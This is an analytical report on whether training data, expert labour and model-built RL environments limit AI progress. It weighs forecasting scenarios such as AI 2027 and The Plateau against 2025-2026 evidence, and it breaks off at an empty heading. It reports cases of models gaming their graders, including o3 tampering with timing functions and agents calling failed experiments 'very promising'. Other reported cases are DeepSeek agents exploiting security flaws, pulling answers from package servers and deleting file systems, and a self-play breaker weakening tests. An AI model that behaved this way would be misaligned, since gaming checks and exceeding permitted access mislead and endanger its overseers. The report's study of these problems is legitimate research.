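### Why the AI-built graders fail

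Özcan and colleagues give two reasons why training on AI-built graders disappoints in their scenario. The first is that each field needs its own grader. This matters only if graders are expensive, and coding agents in the scenario can write them. Even at $2,000 each, the figure Barber and Denain reported for an expensive human-made task, 100,000 graders would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could afford in a recession.

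The second reason, that models trick the graders, is stronger. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 64 times, solves it properly twice and tricks the grader six times. Training reinforces eight attempts, six of which are cheating. On an easier task that the model solves 32 times, six tricks make up only 16% of the reinforced attempts. This could explain why the story's models improve at narrow tasks and stay bad at long ones. But a company can repair a grader once it notices the trick, and the story doesn't explain why companies fail to keep up.

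In its background notes, the Centre for Future Generations supports the claim about tricks with a real case. METR found that OpenAI's o3 model had tampered with timing functions to make its programs look faster. The case shows that models exploit graders, but not that they stop improving when they do. Researchers can test the second point by experiment.

The failure of synthetic data has even less support. The Plateau simply assumes it, listing among its "baseline assumptions" that attempts to create such data "prove costly and ineffective". The background notes call it an open question whether models can sustain progress by training on their own output. They cite Aschenbrenner's passage on the data wall and a 2024 study by Epoch AI both as reasons to think that models might get past a shortage and as warnings of limits and diminishing returns.

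The Centre for Future Generations says its team began with 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine. One of the discarded factors was "Data wall breached", meaning that developers had increased the supply of useful, high-quality text at least fivefold. The team expected a data wall to matter mainly by preventing the automation of AI research, and that automation was already one of the nine factors. In effect, the team chose a future in which AI research is not automated and used the data wall to explain why.

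A fivefold increase in text would last only about two years. By the same rule of thumb, it would be enough for 25 times the computing power, and training compute has been growing four- or fivefold a year. The definition also covers only text, whereas the agents in The Plateau mainly lack graders they can't trick and experience of real tasks.

### The same problem in the study's fastest scenario

Companies in "Take-off", the fastest of the five scenarios, also get less and less from training on text. They respond by building larger models and training each generation on the best reasoning of the last. For work without a clear right answer, such as writing, models rate each other's output against a rubric. Companies also pay office workers large sums to record their screens and keystrokes and add notes.

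In the scenario, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because experiments need computing power. The companies are also "in dire need of richer agentic datasets", meaning records of agents dealing with messy real situations. They offer customers discounts in exchange for using their interactions as training data, including failures such as bungled pizza orders.

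Customers could supply many of these records. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in a thousand shared one agent session a week, OpenAI would collect about 42 million sessions a year, compared with the 5 million day-long recordings that OpenBrain could buy for $4 billion. But most sessions would cover short errands, and a record of a failed pizza order shows that something went wrong without showing how to do it right. Take-off doesn't explain how such records teach an agent to carry out months of research.

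In 2027, the companies train their models on logs of past research until the models can predict which ideas will work, much as the company in Clymer's story does. By the summer of 2028, AI does almost all of the research and manages its own training.

Models trick their graders in Take-off too. In 2026, agents describe failed experiments as "very promising", and AI judges favor models that flatter them. This makes the agents less honest, but they still become excellent researchers. *AI 2027* makes the same assumption. Take-off and The Plateau differ on whether a model can learn a difficult skill from a grader that it can partly fool. Take-off assumes that current models are good enough to evaluate their own work, and it offers no more evidence for this than The Plateau does for the opposite.

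Computing power can't account for much of the early difference. In the Centre's projections, the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. By the end of 2026, that gives the faster scenario a little over twice as much, or about half a year's growth at recent rates. (The Take-off story itself has training compute growing more than fivefold a year, which would widen the gap.)

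In "The Plateau", nobody pays people to record their work or gives customers a discount for their data. Companies would struggle to afford the recordings in a recession, but they should still be able to offer discounts. In "Big AI", another of the five scenarios, companies that are running out of web text offer consumers discounts for their data, and by 2027 their agents can handle projects lasting several weeks. "The Plateau" needs to explain why no company offers such discounts, or why they don't work.

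Take-off shouldn't count as independent support for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts the Centre consulted, and the stories share details such as researchers proposing an idea and hearing that the AI has already tested it.

### What happened to The Plateau's dates

The team stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025, and events soon diverged from The Plateau. In that scenario, investors lose confidence around the end of 2025, but the Government Office for Science reports that outside funding for AI companies more than tripled that year and that the largest technology firms spent more than twice as much on equipment and buildings in 2025 as in 2023.

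Agents also got better at long tasks. The office cites METR's finding that models could complete software tasks of roughly four minutes about half the time in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours by February 2026. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, the length would have reached only about 40 minutes. The tasks are well-defined software problems, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the scenario's agents, which "lose track during lengthy workflows". The figures stop in February 2026, so they can't show whether progress levelled off later that year, as it does in the scenario.

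The story was right that coding agents would become routine, that companies would struggle with reward hacking, and that adoption would be slow. Only about one firm in four used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees at those firms did. But slow adoption didn't scare off investors as it did in the story, where their retreat was an important step in the chain of causes.

Investors kept funding companies through 2025, so the companies could keep buying training material from people. The progress up to February 2026 therefore counts against The Plateau's claim that extra resources bring sharply diminishing returns. It is much weaker evidence about whether models could have made enough good training tasks without human help.

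### How the British scenarios treat data

The Government Office for Science asks whether a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms will hold AI back, and each of its scenarios combines these limits differently.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens to data |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Good datasets for many specialised jobs are scarce, which helps slow progress after 2028 |
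| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Data plays no part in the slowdown, which comes from a shortage of computing power |
| Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most mental tasks | Shortages of good data and computing power reduce the gains from automating AI research |
| Transformation Economy | Matches an average person at most mental tasks | The same shortages appear, and large companies' private datasets help keep competitors out |
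| Take-Off | Beats experts at almost all mental tasks | Companies spend billions on synthetic data and pay people to record tasks that AI still finds hard |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe AI in 2030 in almost the same words, but only Slow Burn includes a shortage of data. In Slow Burn, computing power is also scarce and model designs have reached their limits, so a reader can't tell how much the data shortage contributes to the slowdown, or whether progress would have slowed without it.

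The office gives each scenario a score from 1 to 5 for AI capability, and data is one of several factors in that score. Like the Centre, it treats a data shortage as a possible explanation for slow progress and doesn't vary it separately. A department can use the scenarios to test whether its plans would survive slow progress, but not to estimate how likely a data shortage is to cause it.

The office's evidence is mostly about text. It reports that the datasets used to train leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year and that public human-written text may run out before 2030. At that growth rate, datasets would go from the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 in 2024 to 480 trillion, Aschenbrenner's rough ceiling for web text, in late 2027. A slowdown after 2028 would fit a shortage of text quite well.

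But the companies in Slow Burn lack datasets for specialised work. The office says only, in general terms, that scarce data in fields such as healthcare, science and public administration could increasingly hold models back. It also acknowledges that images, synthetic data and RL environments may provide enough material to keep scaling until 2030, and that training models to reason takes less human data. This evidence is compatible with all five scenarios.

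The office gives graders less attention, but it does say that gains in math and coding may not carry over to work that is hard to check, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Human-level AI could arrive before 2030 if, for example, developers find good ways to score such work or if skills learned on easily checked tasks are enough. The office thinks that fully automating AI research will probably require models to master this hard-to-check work. In Take-Off, models master it, without an explanation of how.

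Take-Off's use of paid recordings is also odd. From 2029, its leading systems outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks and almost never make mistakes, yet companies still pay people to record themselves doing whatever AI finds hard. Perhaps AI still struggles with a few tasks, or the payments happen before 2029. Either way, human data stays valuable much longer than in *AI 2027*, which last mentions contractors in January 2027.

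It's too early to check slowdowns that begin after 2028 against events, but the slow scenarios may set AI's abilities in 2030 too low. In these scenarios, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that take an experienced person days. The office's introduction mentions early signs in 2026 that models can do coding tasks lasting weeks, though perhaps less reliably than the office has in mind for 2030.

Even the two middle scenarios, which are meant to show progress continuing at its current pace, look cautious. Their systems can complete tasks that would take a person "a month or longer". If METR's 12-hour figure doubled every seven months, it would reach about 1,140 hours by the end of 2029, or nearly seven months of full-time work. The office could reasonably respond that it didn't extrapolate from any one benchmark and that METR's software tasks are easier to check than most work.

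## What AI companies bought from people in 2025 and 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays roughly 20,000 people $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year, to record themselves doing long tasks. By late 2026, a few months before that part of the story is set, real AI companies were paying experts about the same hourly rate. Together they were probably buying as many hours as OpenBrain does, although no published data show one company buying that many. But much of the money went to practice tasks, scoring guides and copies of office software instead of recordings, and the longest piece of work described in public accounts takes about a week.

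### What the companies spent

AI companies seldom publish what they spend on data, so most figures come from leaked plans and from suppliers. According to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. At a steady growth rate, OpenAI would spend about $2.3 billion in 2027, a little over half of OpenBrain's budget, and wouldn't pass $4 billion a year until 2029.

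The story looks more accurate if we compare data spending with computing costs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as triple the 2025 figure. So $1 billion was equal to about 6% of OpenAI's computing bill in 2025, compared with 10% at OpenBrain. For 2026, 6% of the bill would be $3 billion.

OpenAI may have spent much less than that. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of only $500 million for training data in 2026 and reports that OpenAI expects the cost to fall. The forecast may cover only some purchases, such as text licences, and exclude contractors. Otherwise it is hard to reconcile with a plan to spend $8 billion in 2030.

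In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That would have been a large sum for the company, which spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It looks smaller beside Anthropic's later spending on computing and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

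*Feeding the machine*, a feature in The Verge, gives a rough estimate from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for the whole industry in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies, but warns that there are no good statistics. The suppliers' revenues suggest a lower figure. In the table, Scale AI's revenue comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), Surge AI's from Dataconomy, and Turing's from Sourcery's *Inside The $2.2B AI Research Accelerator*. The Information reported Handshake's revenue and a figure for Mercor in the first half of 2026, from which Mercor's 2025 revenue is calculated. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated Mercor's later revenue. Annual rates are recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

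| Supplier | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | More than $1.4 billion in 2024 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024 |
| Turing | Annual rate of $300 million in 2024 |
| Mercor | About $360 million in 2025; annual rate of $3 billion by October 2026 |
| Handshake | Annual rate of $550 million in January 2026, later nearly $1 billion |

The figures for Scale, Surge, Turing and Mercor up to the end of 2025 add up to about $3.3 billion. Scale then lost much of its business with other AI companies after Meta bought a large stake in it. To reach $10 billion, AI companies would have had to spend about $6.7 billion more on smaller suppliers, their own data teams and other material. That's possible, but Transformer's vaguer estimate of "billions a year" is more likely to be right.

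Spending more also doesn't guarantee a company better data than its competitors. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an environment costs four or five times as much if the supplier agrees not to sell it to anyone else, so competitors presumably train on a lot of the same material. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to RL environments helped those developers' models a great deal. In defending *AI 2027*, Dean said that where expert labor matters, the company with the most money wins, but that is less likely if its rivals can buy the same products.

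### How many people worked, and for how much

Suppliers advertise large workforces. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, said in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network had more than five million experts. He was announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. beSpacific gives a more useful figure for Mercor, about 30,000 people working on its platform each week, and reports that Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees.

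Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. On revenue of $3 billion a year, that comes to about $2 billion. Divided among five million people, it would be about $400 each a year, or about four hours' pay.

We can estimate the hours from what Mercor pays its contractors. In October 2025, it was paying more than 30,000 of them over $1.5 million a day, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. Briefly's *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* puts their average pay at $95 an hour. At that rate, $1.5 million a day would buy 5.8 million hours a year, or about 2,900 full-time workers. By October 2026, $2 billion would buy 21 million hours at the same pay, or about 10,500 full-time workers. That's half of OpenBrain's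 workforce, but it was shared among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mercor's other customers.

The 2025 figures also imply that the average contractor worked less than four hours a week. At that pace, a contractor would need most of a year to record a 170-hour project. OpenBrain's plan requires people who can work full-time on one project for weeks, and a supplier with 30,000 occasional workers may have few such people.

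*AI 2027* is almost exactly right about average pay, but rates vary a lot by profession. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. One advertisement for copywriters started at $45.

However, the scenario's calculation leaves out the supplier's share. If contractors get two-thirds of what the customer pays, an hour for which the contractor earns $95 costs the customer about $142, and $4 billion buys only about 14,000 full-time workers. A company can avoid paying the supplier's share by hiring people directly. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and that xAI has recruited its own tutors from the start. Suppliers' revenues don't include the work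 done by these direct hires.

### Project Mercury

The best-documented purchase of expert work is OpenAI's Project Mercury. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reported that more than 100 former investment bankers, from firms such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, were working on it for $150 an hour. Some current business students had also joined. Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took one test on financial statements and another on building a financial model, a spreadsheet that calculates how a deal would affect a company's finances.

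Participants submit one such model a week. They write a request in simple terms, perhaps for a model of a company going public, and then build the spreadsheet themselves. They follow the industry's conventions down to margin widths and italics for percentages. A reviewer comments on the work, the participant fixes any problems, and the result goes into OpenAI's systems.

This is close to the first step in *AI 2027*, since a company is paying professionals to do realistic work so that a model can learn it. But the professionals were reportedly told to submit a finished spreadsheet, not a recording of themselves making it. The formulas show how the numbers depend on each other, but not what the banker did first, which approach they abandoned, or how they noticed a mistake. OpenBrain needs its recordings to teach these skills. A grader can still compare a model's attempts with the finished spreadsheet.

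The project is also small. If 100 people each produce 50 spreadsheets a year and spend 20 hours on each, OpenAI gets 5,000 spreadsheets for $15 million, not counting the supplier's share. OpenBrain's budget would pay for more than 260 projects of this size. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, so a Project Mercury for each would cost about $12 billion, which a leading AI company could afford over several years. However, 5,000 examples may not be enough to learn an occupation, and most occupations involve more than one kind of task.

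Recordings of real work are harder to get, as Meta found when it logged its own employees' keystrokes. Few businesses want to share such records with AI companies, because a competitor could benefit from what the model learns. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the researcher Tom Davidson, notes that business customers currently want a promise that AI companies will never train on their data. AI companies can get around this by hiring businesses' former employees, who can recreate the kind of work they used to do without handing over their old employer's files.

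### From labels to rubrics

AI companies used to buy much simpler work. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes how suppliers such as Scale hired people in poor countries for fairly simple labeling jobs early in the AI boom. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) say in *Sweatshop data is over* that these workers often earned just a few dollars an hour. A worker might mark the objects in a photograph or pick the better of two chatbot answers. This was enough while models still got basic things wrong, but someone without legal training can't reliably find mistakes in a contract written by a good model.

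AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, lists of what a good answer must contain, for work that automatic tests can't grade. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a magazine feature, describes this work through the experience of Katya, a writer who had lost her content marketing work to AI. Mercor put her in a group of several hundred people who invented questions that users might ask, wrote ideal answers, and listed in detail what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

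At $45 an hour, four hours of rubric writing would cost $180, or about $270 with the supplier's share. That's near the bottom of the $200 to $2,000 range that Barber and Denain found for RL tasks, so rubric writing could account for a good part of a task's price.

Real companies are paying people for much of the judgment that OpenBrain's models supply in *AI 2027*. Kourabi and Patel found that people still wrote most rubrics in early 2026, though some companies were trying to have models write them.

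### Copies of office software

AI companies also buy simulated software for their models to practice on. The Information reported that developers were teaching models to use Salesforce's sales software, Zendesk's customer support tools and Cerner's health records. Suppliers hire programmers to copy a website or an office program so that the model can make thousands of mistakes without affecting real customers. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 500 would cost $10 million. A good copy of something as complicated as Slack can cost about $300,000.

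The tasks cost more than the software. One copied program can support hundreds of tasks, and at Barber and Denain's prices, 300 tasks would cost between $60,000 and $600,000. Programmers build the software, but doctors, lawyers and accountants write the assignments, the expected solutions and the scoring rules. AI could therefore make the software almost free, as it does in *AI 2027*, without reducing the total cost much.

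Copied software also has advantages over recordings because the company can keep using it, writing harder tasks as the model improves, and the model's successful attempts can serve as demonstrations. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI feeds the records of earlier runs back into training, so the model produces many of the step-by-step records that OpenBrain buys from people.

Some companies still lean towards imitation. One founder told Barber and Denain that this is more common among companies behind the leaders, because RL is hard to run at a very large scale. OpenBrain is the leader, so its choice is a little odd.

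Suppliers have responded to the demand. Surge set up a separate organization to build environments, and in July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications. In *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, Palazzolo reported a $750 million valuation for Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells environments.

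Mercor's revenue has grown fastest during the move to environments, and the company still pays most of it to people, so environments don't appear to have replaced experts.

### Are experts really scarce?

Several suppliers say that human expertise limits how fast AI can improve. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of experts holds back this work. His company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Designing good tasks requires people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warned that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop."

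McIntyre also thinks that recordings of experts at work, which OpenBrain plans to use, are probably too unstructured for current training methods. A recording of someone's working day contains a lot of irrelevant clicking and may not show why they made the most important decision. OpenBrain could reduce the problem by asking people to explain what they are doing, but then they would work more slowly and each recording would cost more.

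Besiroglu and colleagues, who run Mechanize, argue that the bottleneck to AI progress is now experts' tacit knowledge, meaning what they know how to do but have never written down. They think occasional contractors won't be enough, however skilled. To teach a model to run a large company's servers, for example, specialists would have to work full-time for months on tasks that test whether the systems survive failures and attacks.

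Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, describes a Mercor project in which 100 people looked for mistakes made by an AI agent. At first everyone found them easily, but six months later only 20 still could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and tasks that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again. Foody concludes that AI companies will need people for as long as people can do anything that agents can't.

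That may be true, but the people in his example came to produce far fewer tasks. If each ten-hour task takes a person ten hours to write and check, 100 people working full-time produce 400 a week. With 30-minute tasks, they could produce 8,000. His conclusion is also compatible with *AI 2027*, where people can soon do almost nothing that AI can't.

All three companies have a commercial interest in the claim, since Mercor sells experts' time and Mechanize and Trajectory Labs sell environments. Mechanize's essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers, and its argument that contractors aren't enough is also a case against buying from companies like Mercor.

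Other people in the business disagree about what is difficult. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a smaller AI company worried about contractors secretly using AI to do the tasks, which would defeat the purpose of paying them.

The market mostly supports this second view. According to Sacra, Mercor's revenue grew about fourfold in the first ten months of 2026. Handshake's AI business grew from at most $10 million a year to nearly $1 billion in about a year. Suppliers couldn't have grown like this without finding suitable people. Katya's experience also suggests that ordinary professionals are plentiful. Mercor paused her project two days after she joined and then cancelled it. When the company offered her other work, she took it at once and worked until she had to sleep.

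Evidence from outside the suppliers is mixed. The AlphaGo researcher David Silver raised $1.1 billion to build AI without human data, according to Awesome Agents' *Anthropic tops OpenAI, $40B Google deal, and AI agents cause real damage*. This shows that investors take the idea seriously, though Silver has as much reason to be optimistic about it as Foody has to be sceptical. Davidson, who has no data to sell, thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. He writes in Forethought's essay that if skills learned through RL don't carry over well to new tasks, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the researchers' work.

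McIntyre's point about scarce experts probably matters most here. Companies can hire plenty of lawyers and software engineers for a few hours a week, but most people with excellent taste in AI research already work for AI companies. OpenBrain could hire 20,000 contractors without getting many of these people. It would have to record its own best researchers explaining their decisions, which would take time away from their research.

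## Can models build their own training environments?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's automated programmers start mass-producing training environments in March 2027. DeepSeek was already using models to build them in 2025, and by late 2026 researchers had used models to build tasks for hundreds of occupations. The method works well when a program can check the answer. OpenBrain also needs environments that teach research taste, and there is much less evidence that models can build those.

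### How a model builds a task

DeepSeek described the whole process in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). One example task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's lunch and dinner must together cost less than 350 yuan, and both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a lot of searching, but a short program can quickly check a proposed plan.

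A model builds such a task as follows:

1. It starts with a category, such as travel planning, and fills a database with relevant information that it finds online or makes up.
2. It writes tools for using the database, such as one that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It proposes an easy task and writes two programs, one that solves the task with those tools and one that grades the answer. It revises them until the solution passes.
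4. It makes the task harder, updates both programs, and adds tools if it needs them.
5. The model in training attempts each task 100 times, and DeepSeek discards any task that it never solves.

This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The model that built them solved only 12% of a sample of 50 tasks on its first try, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%. A model can build tasks that it usually fails because it starts with a task it has already solved and gradually adds conditions.

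The third step is weak because the same model writes the solution and the grader, and it may change either one to make them agree. If it misreads the 350 yuan as a limit for each meal, both programs will contain the same mistake and the task will pass. Their agreement shows that the task has a solution, but not that the grader checks what the traveler asked for.

Many tasks built by models can't be solved at first, for instance because a simulated program lacks a necessary tool. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reusable parts to build 5,465 environments covering 223 applications, so that repairing one part can fix many environments. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable tasks from 71.6% to 88.3%.

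DeepSeek took its model from the end of the imitation stage and trained it with RL on the synthetic tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use in environments that weren't in its training.

### Self-play on real software

Researchers at Meta tried a more ambitious method in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model plays two roles, breaker and fixer. The breaker works out how to run a program's tests, damages the code and weakens the tests to hide the damage. The fixer gets the tests that the breaker weakened or removed, and has to repair the code until they pass. The fixer's failed repairs are then used as new bugs.

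The fixer makes eight attempts at each bug. If a share *s* of them succeeds, the breaker scores 1 − 1.8*s*, which is 0.775 when one attempt succeeds and 0.1 when four do. It scores −0.8 if all the attempts succeed or all fail, and −1 if the bug is invalid. Automatic checks catch invalid bugs. One check restores the damaged files one at a time and rejects the bug unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass.

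The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had not yet been trained with RL. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. They also trained the same model on the same programs with human-written or human-selected bug descriptions and tests. The self-play version scored higher throughout training.

This is the clearest evidence here that model-built tasks can beat human ones, though it comes from one fairly small model and 150 training steps. The breaker's instructions mattered more than the careful scoring of difficulty, which contributed almost nothing. When the researchers just asked for bugs, the breaker mostly made trivial one-line changes. It produced the most useful bugs when they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo old changes that human programmers had made to the project.

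Aschenbrenner hoped for an equivalent of AlphaGo's games against itself. The Meta researchers explain why training a breaker against a fixer isn't quite the same. In Go, a player can only do well by beating its opponent. But a breaker could get nearly the best possible score indefinitely by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the fixer does. It could also keep setting longer multiplication problems, always at the right difficulty, and the fixer would learn only multiplication.

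The researchers therefore recommend keeping the breaker close to real software and stopping before it discovers such strategies. This is sensible, but it limits how far self-play can go on its own, which fits poorly with the word "superintelligent" in their title.

They make a similar objection to Absolute Zero, an earlier method in which a model invents its own coding problems with almost no outside material. A person alone with Python could learn everything about the language but none of the knowledge that programmers have built into real software.

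### Office work, by imitation

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 612 occupations with model-built tasks. In one task, the agent has to recommend a supplier of shipping cartons by combining demand forecasts, price lists and delivery charges from several files.

When a model makes up such files, they easily contradict each other. A summary might include a discount that the forecast quantities don't qualify for. So the system first works backwards from the recommendation to every fact it requires, and decides where each fact should appear. A trial agent then attempts the task and reports problems, and a repair agent fixes them without doing the analysis. It might add a missing freight charge, but not compare the suppliers. In a test on 5,000 tasks, planning and repair together cut the share of tasks with contradictory files from 32.8% to 4.8%.

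The system produced 112,686 tasks and needed no grader. GLM-5.3, a strong model from Z.ai, did the tasks, and weaker models learned to imitate it. The researchers tested the weaker models on GDPval-AA, a set of professional assignments on which a model judges competitors' work and gives them chess-style ratings. A 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 rose from 879 to 1565. With that gap, the judge should prefer the trained version over the original about 98% of the time.

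OpenAI's Project Mercury pays bankers about $3,000 per spreadsheet, assuming each takes about 20 hours. At that price, 112,686 demonstrations would cost about $340 million. A company with access to a better model can evidently get many useful demonstrations without paying professionals for them.

Adding tasks soon stopped helping much, though. The first 5,000 added 447 of the 686 points, and the last 35,000 or so added only 13. The choice of teacher mattered more. When a weaker DeepSeek model demonstrated the same 30,000 tasks, the student finished 235 points lower, while going from 30,000 tasks to the full set added 82 points.

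None of the students overtook GLM-5.3, which scored 1646. OpenBrain has the strongest model in its story, so it would have to make a better teacher by amplifying that model. GLM-5.3 may also have learned partly from human work, since Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells data to Z.ai. If so, the students benefited from experts' work that their developers didn't have to buy.

### A production line at DeepSeek

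By September 2026, DeepSeek was training a model to build better tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rewarding the model for tasks that are difficult and contain no serious errors. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does something similar six months later.

For coding tasks, one agent checks that a project can run and that a program can verify changes to it, then designs a task. Another sets up the software, writes tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several agents attempt the task. An inspector looks for mistakes, mismatches between the description and the grader, and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back. This partly addresses the weakness in DeepSeek's earlier process, because the agent that wrote the grader no longer makes the final decision about it.

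DeepSeek used established training algorithms and attributes essentially all of the improvement at this stage to better data and environments. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the new model scores 1600 on GDPval-AA, and a July version of its predecessor scores 1427. But DeepSeek also changed the model's design and its first stage of training, so those scores can't confirm that explanation. The company says its model's ability to build tasks "remains far from perfect".

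### What people still supply

| Work | What models make | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, synthetic tasks | Databases, tools, tasks, solutions and graders | Web pages that the model searches for information |
| *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* | Bugs, repairs and scripts for running tests | Code projects with their tests, working installations and instructions for the breaker |
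| Zeng and colleagues | Requests, many of the files and all the demonstrations | Descriptions of occupations and skills, and real professional documents |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Simulated tools, tasks, tests and repairs | Records of staff and partners using the model, reports of its failures, and public code |

Every model in the table also learned first from an enormous amount of human text.

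Fully synthetic environments accounted for about 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks DeepSeek used in training in 2025. The rest used real tools, such as web search and programming software, although models wrote the questions for most of them. To make the coding tasks, DeepSeek searched millions of problem reports and fixes on GitHub.

Other recent projects also rely on human work where a mistake would be serious. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a way to vary existing environments while keeping their human-built graders. *SWE-growth* (2026) starts its bug-making model on real problems and developers' fixes. *Micius-Flash* (2026) turns expert-reviewed situations from real semiconductor work into environments.

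People in these projects seldom write each task themselves. They provide a starting point, and the models turn it into many tasks. Most of the starting points already existed for other reasons, so nobody had to pay to have them made. DeepSeek also asks its staff and partners to volunteer records of their ordinary work with the model, which is roughly what Cotra imagined Magma doing.

Someone also has to decide what a model should practice next. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a model receives a summary of its failures after each stage of RL and redesigns its environment for the next stage. The experiment uses a small artificial world, and the paper describes improving environments as "still largely a manual process" elsewhere.

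### Grading work without a clear answer

OpenBrain's plan depends on models becoming good judges of subjective work. The most encouraging result comes from mathematics, where a special version of DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote proofs in ordinary language, graded them, and revised them until it gave itself a perfect mark or reached a limit on revisions. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. No simple test can grade such proofs, so the model's own judgment must have been fairly good, though a proof is still either right or wrong, unlike a research plan.

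For general requests, DeepSeek uses a model that scores answers against a rubric specific to each request. *QUEST* (2026) describes using RL to train models to write research reports, with synthetic tasks that break a good report into a tree of requirements. The largest QUEST model (35 billion parameters) had the best overall results among recent open models on eight benchmarks. This shows that model-made rubrics can help with long written work. However, the tasks involve finding facts, combining them and citing sources, so a rubric can list the facts a report should contain. Nobody can write such a list for a discovery that hasn't happened yet.

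The Meta researchers avoided the problem by not having their breaker write complaints in ordinary language, partly because they found free-form text hard to grade automatically. Zeng and colleagues left RL on their office tasks for future work.

The benchmarks have a related problem, since models judge many of the results too. Gemini compared the students' work on GDPval-AA, and its judgments might reflect the polished style the students picked up from GLM-5.3 rather than better work. Reassuringly, the 35-billion-parameter student also rose from 28.9 to 62.4 on JobBench, where any grading done by a model was done by Claude. Still, as METR found with code changes, work that passes automatic grading may not satisfy professionals.

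### Models that cheat

DeepSeek's agents often tried to cheat during RL. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and others obtained answers from servers that distribute software packages. Agents also broke their environments by accident, sometimes by deleting the whole file system. The company now restricts each agent's network access and counts a crash as a failed attempt.

As further precautions in its coding tests, DeepSeek limited internet access, deleted project histories and cleared stored files that might contain answers. Some agents still looked for exploits. On one security benchmark, they took apart core components of the Ubuntu operating system in search of vulnerabilities. DeepSeek doesn't report how often any of this happened, so its account shows that the problem persists in a leading developer's training but not how much damage it does.

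Zeng and colleagues found that 96 of 5,000 tasks made with their simplest method leaked part of the answer or offered a shortcut. More careful planning raised the number to 168, possibly because listing every fact made it easier to put a derived result in the request by mistake. Repairs reduced the number to 42.

That is under 1% of tasks, but even a few flawed tasks could distort RL on hard problems. Suppose a model succeeds without a shortcut in 2% of its attempts, and finds the shortcut in half of its attempts on flawed tasks. If 168 of 5,000 tasks were flawed, about 47% of its successes would come from shortcuts. If 42 were flawed, about 18% would. A company whose models build millions of tasks that they rarely solve would therefore need a very low rate of flawed tasks, or a way to detect tasks with suspiciously high success rates.

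### From practice tasks to long projects

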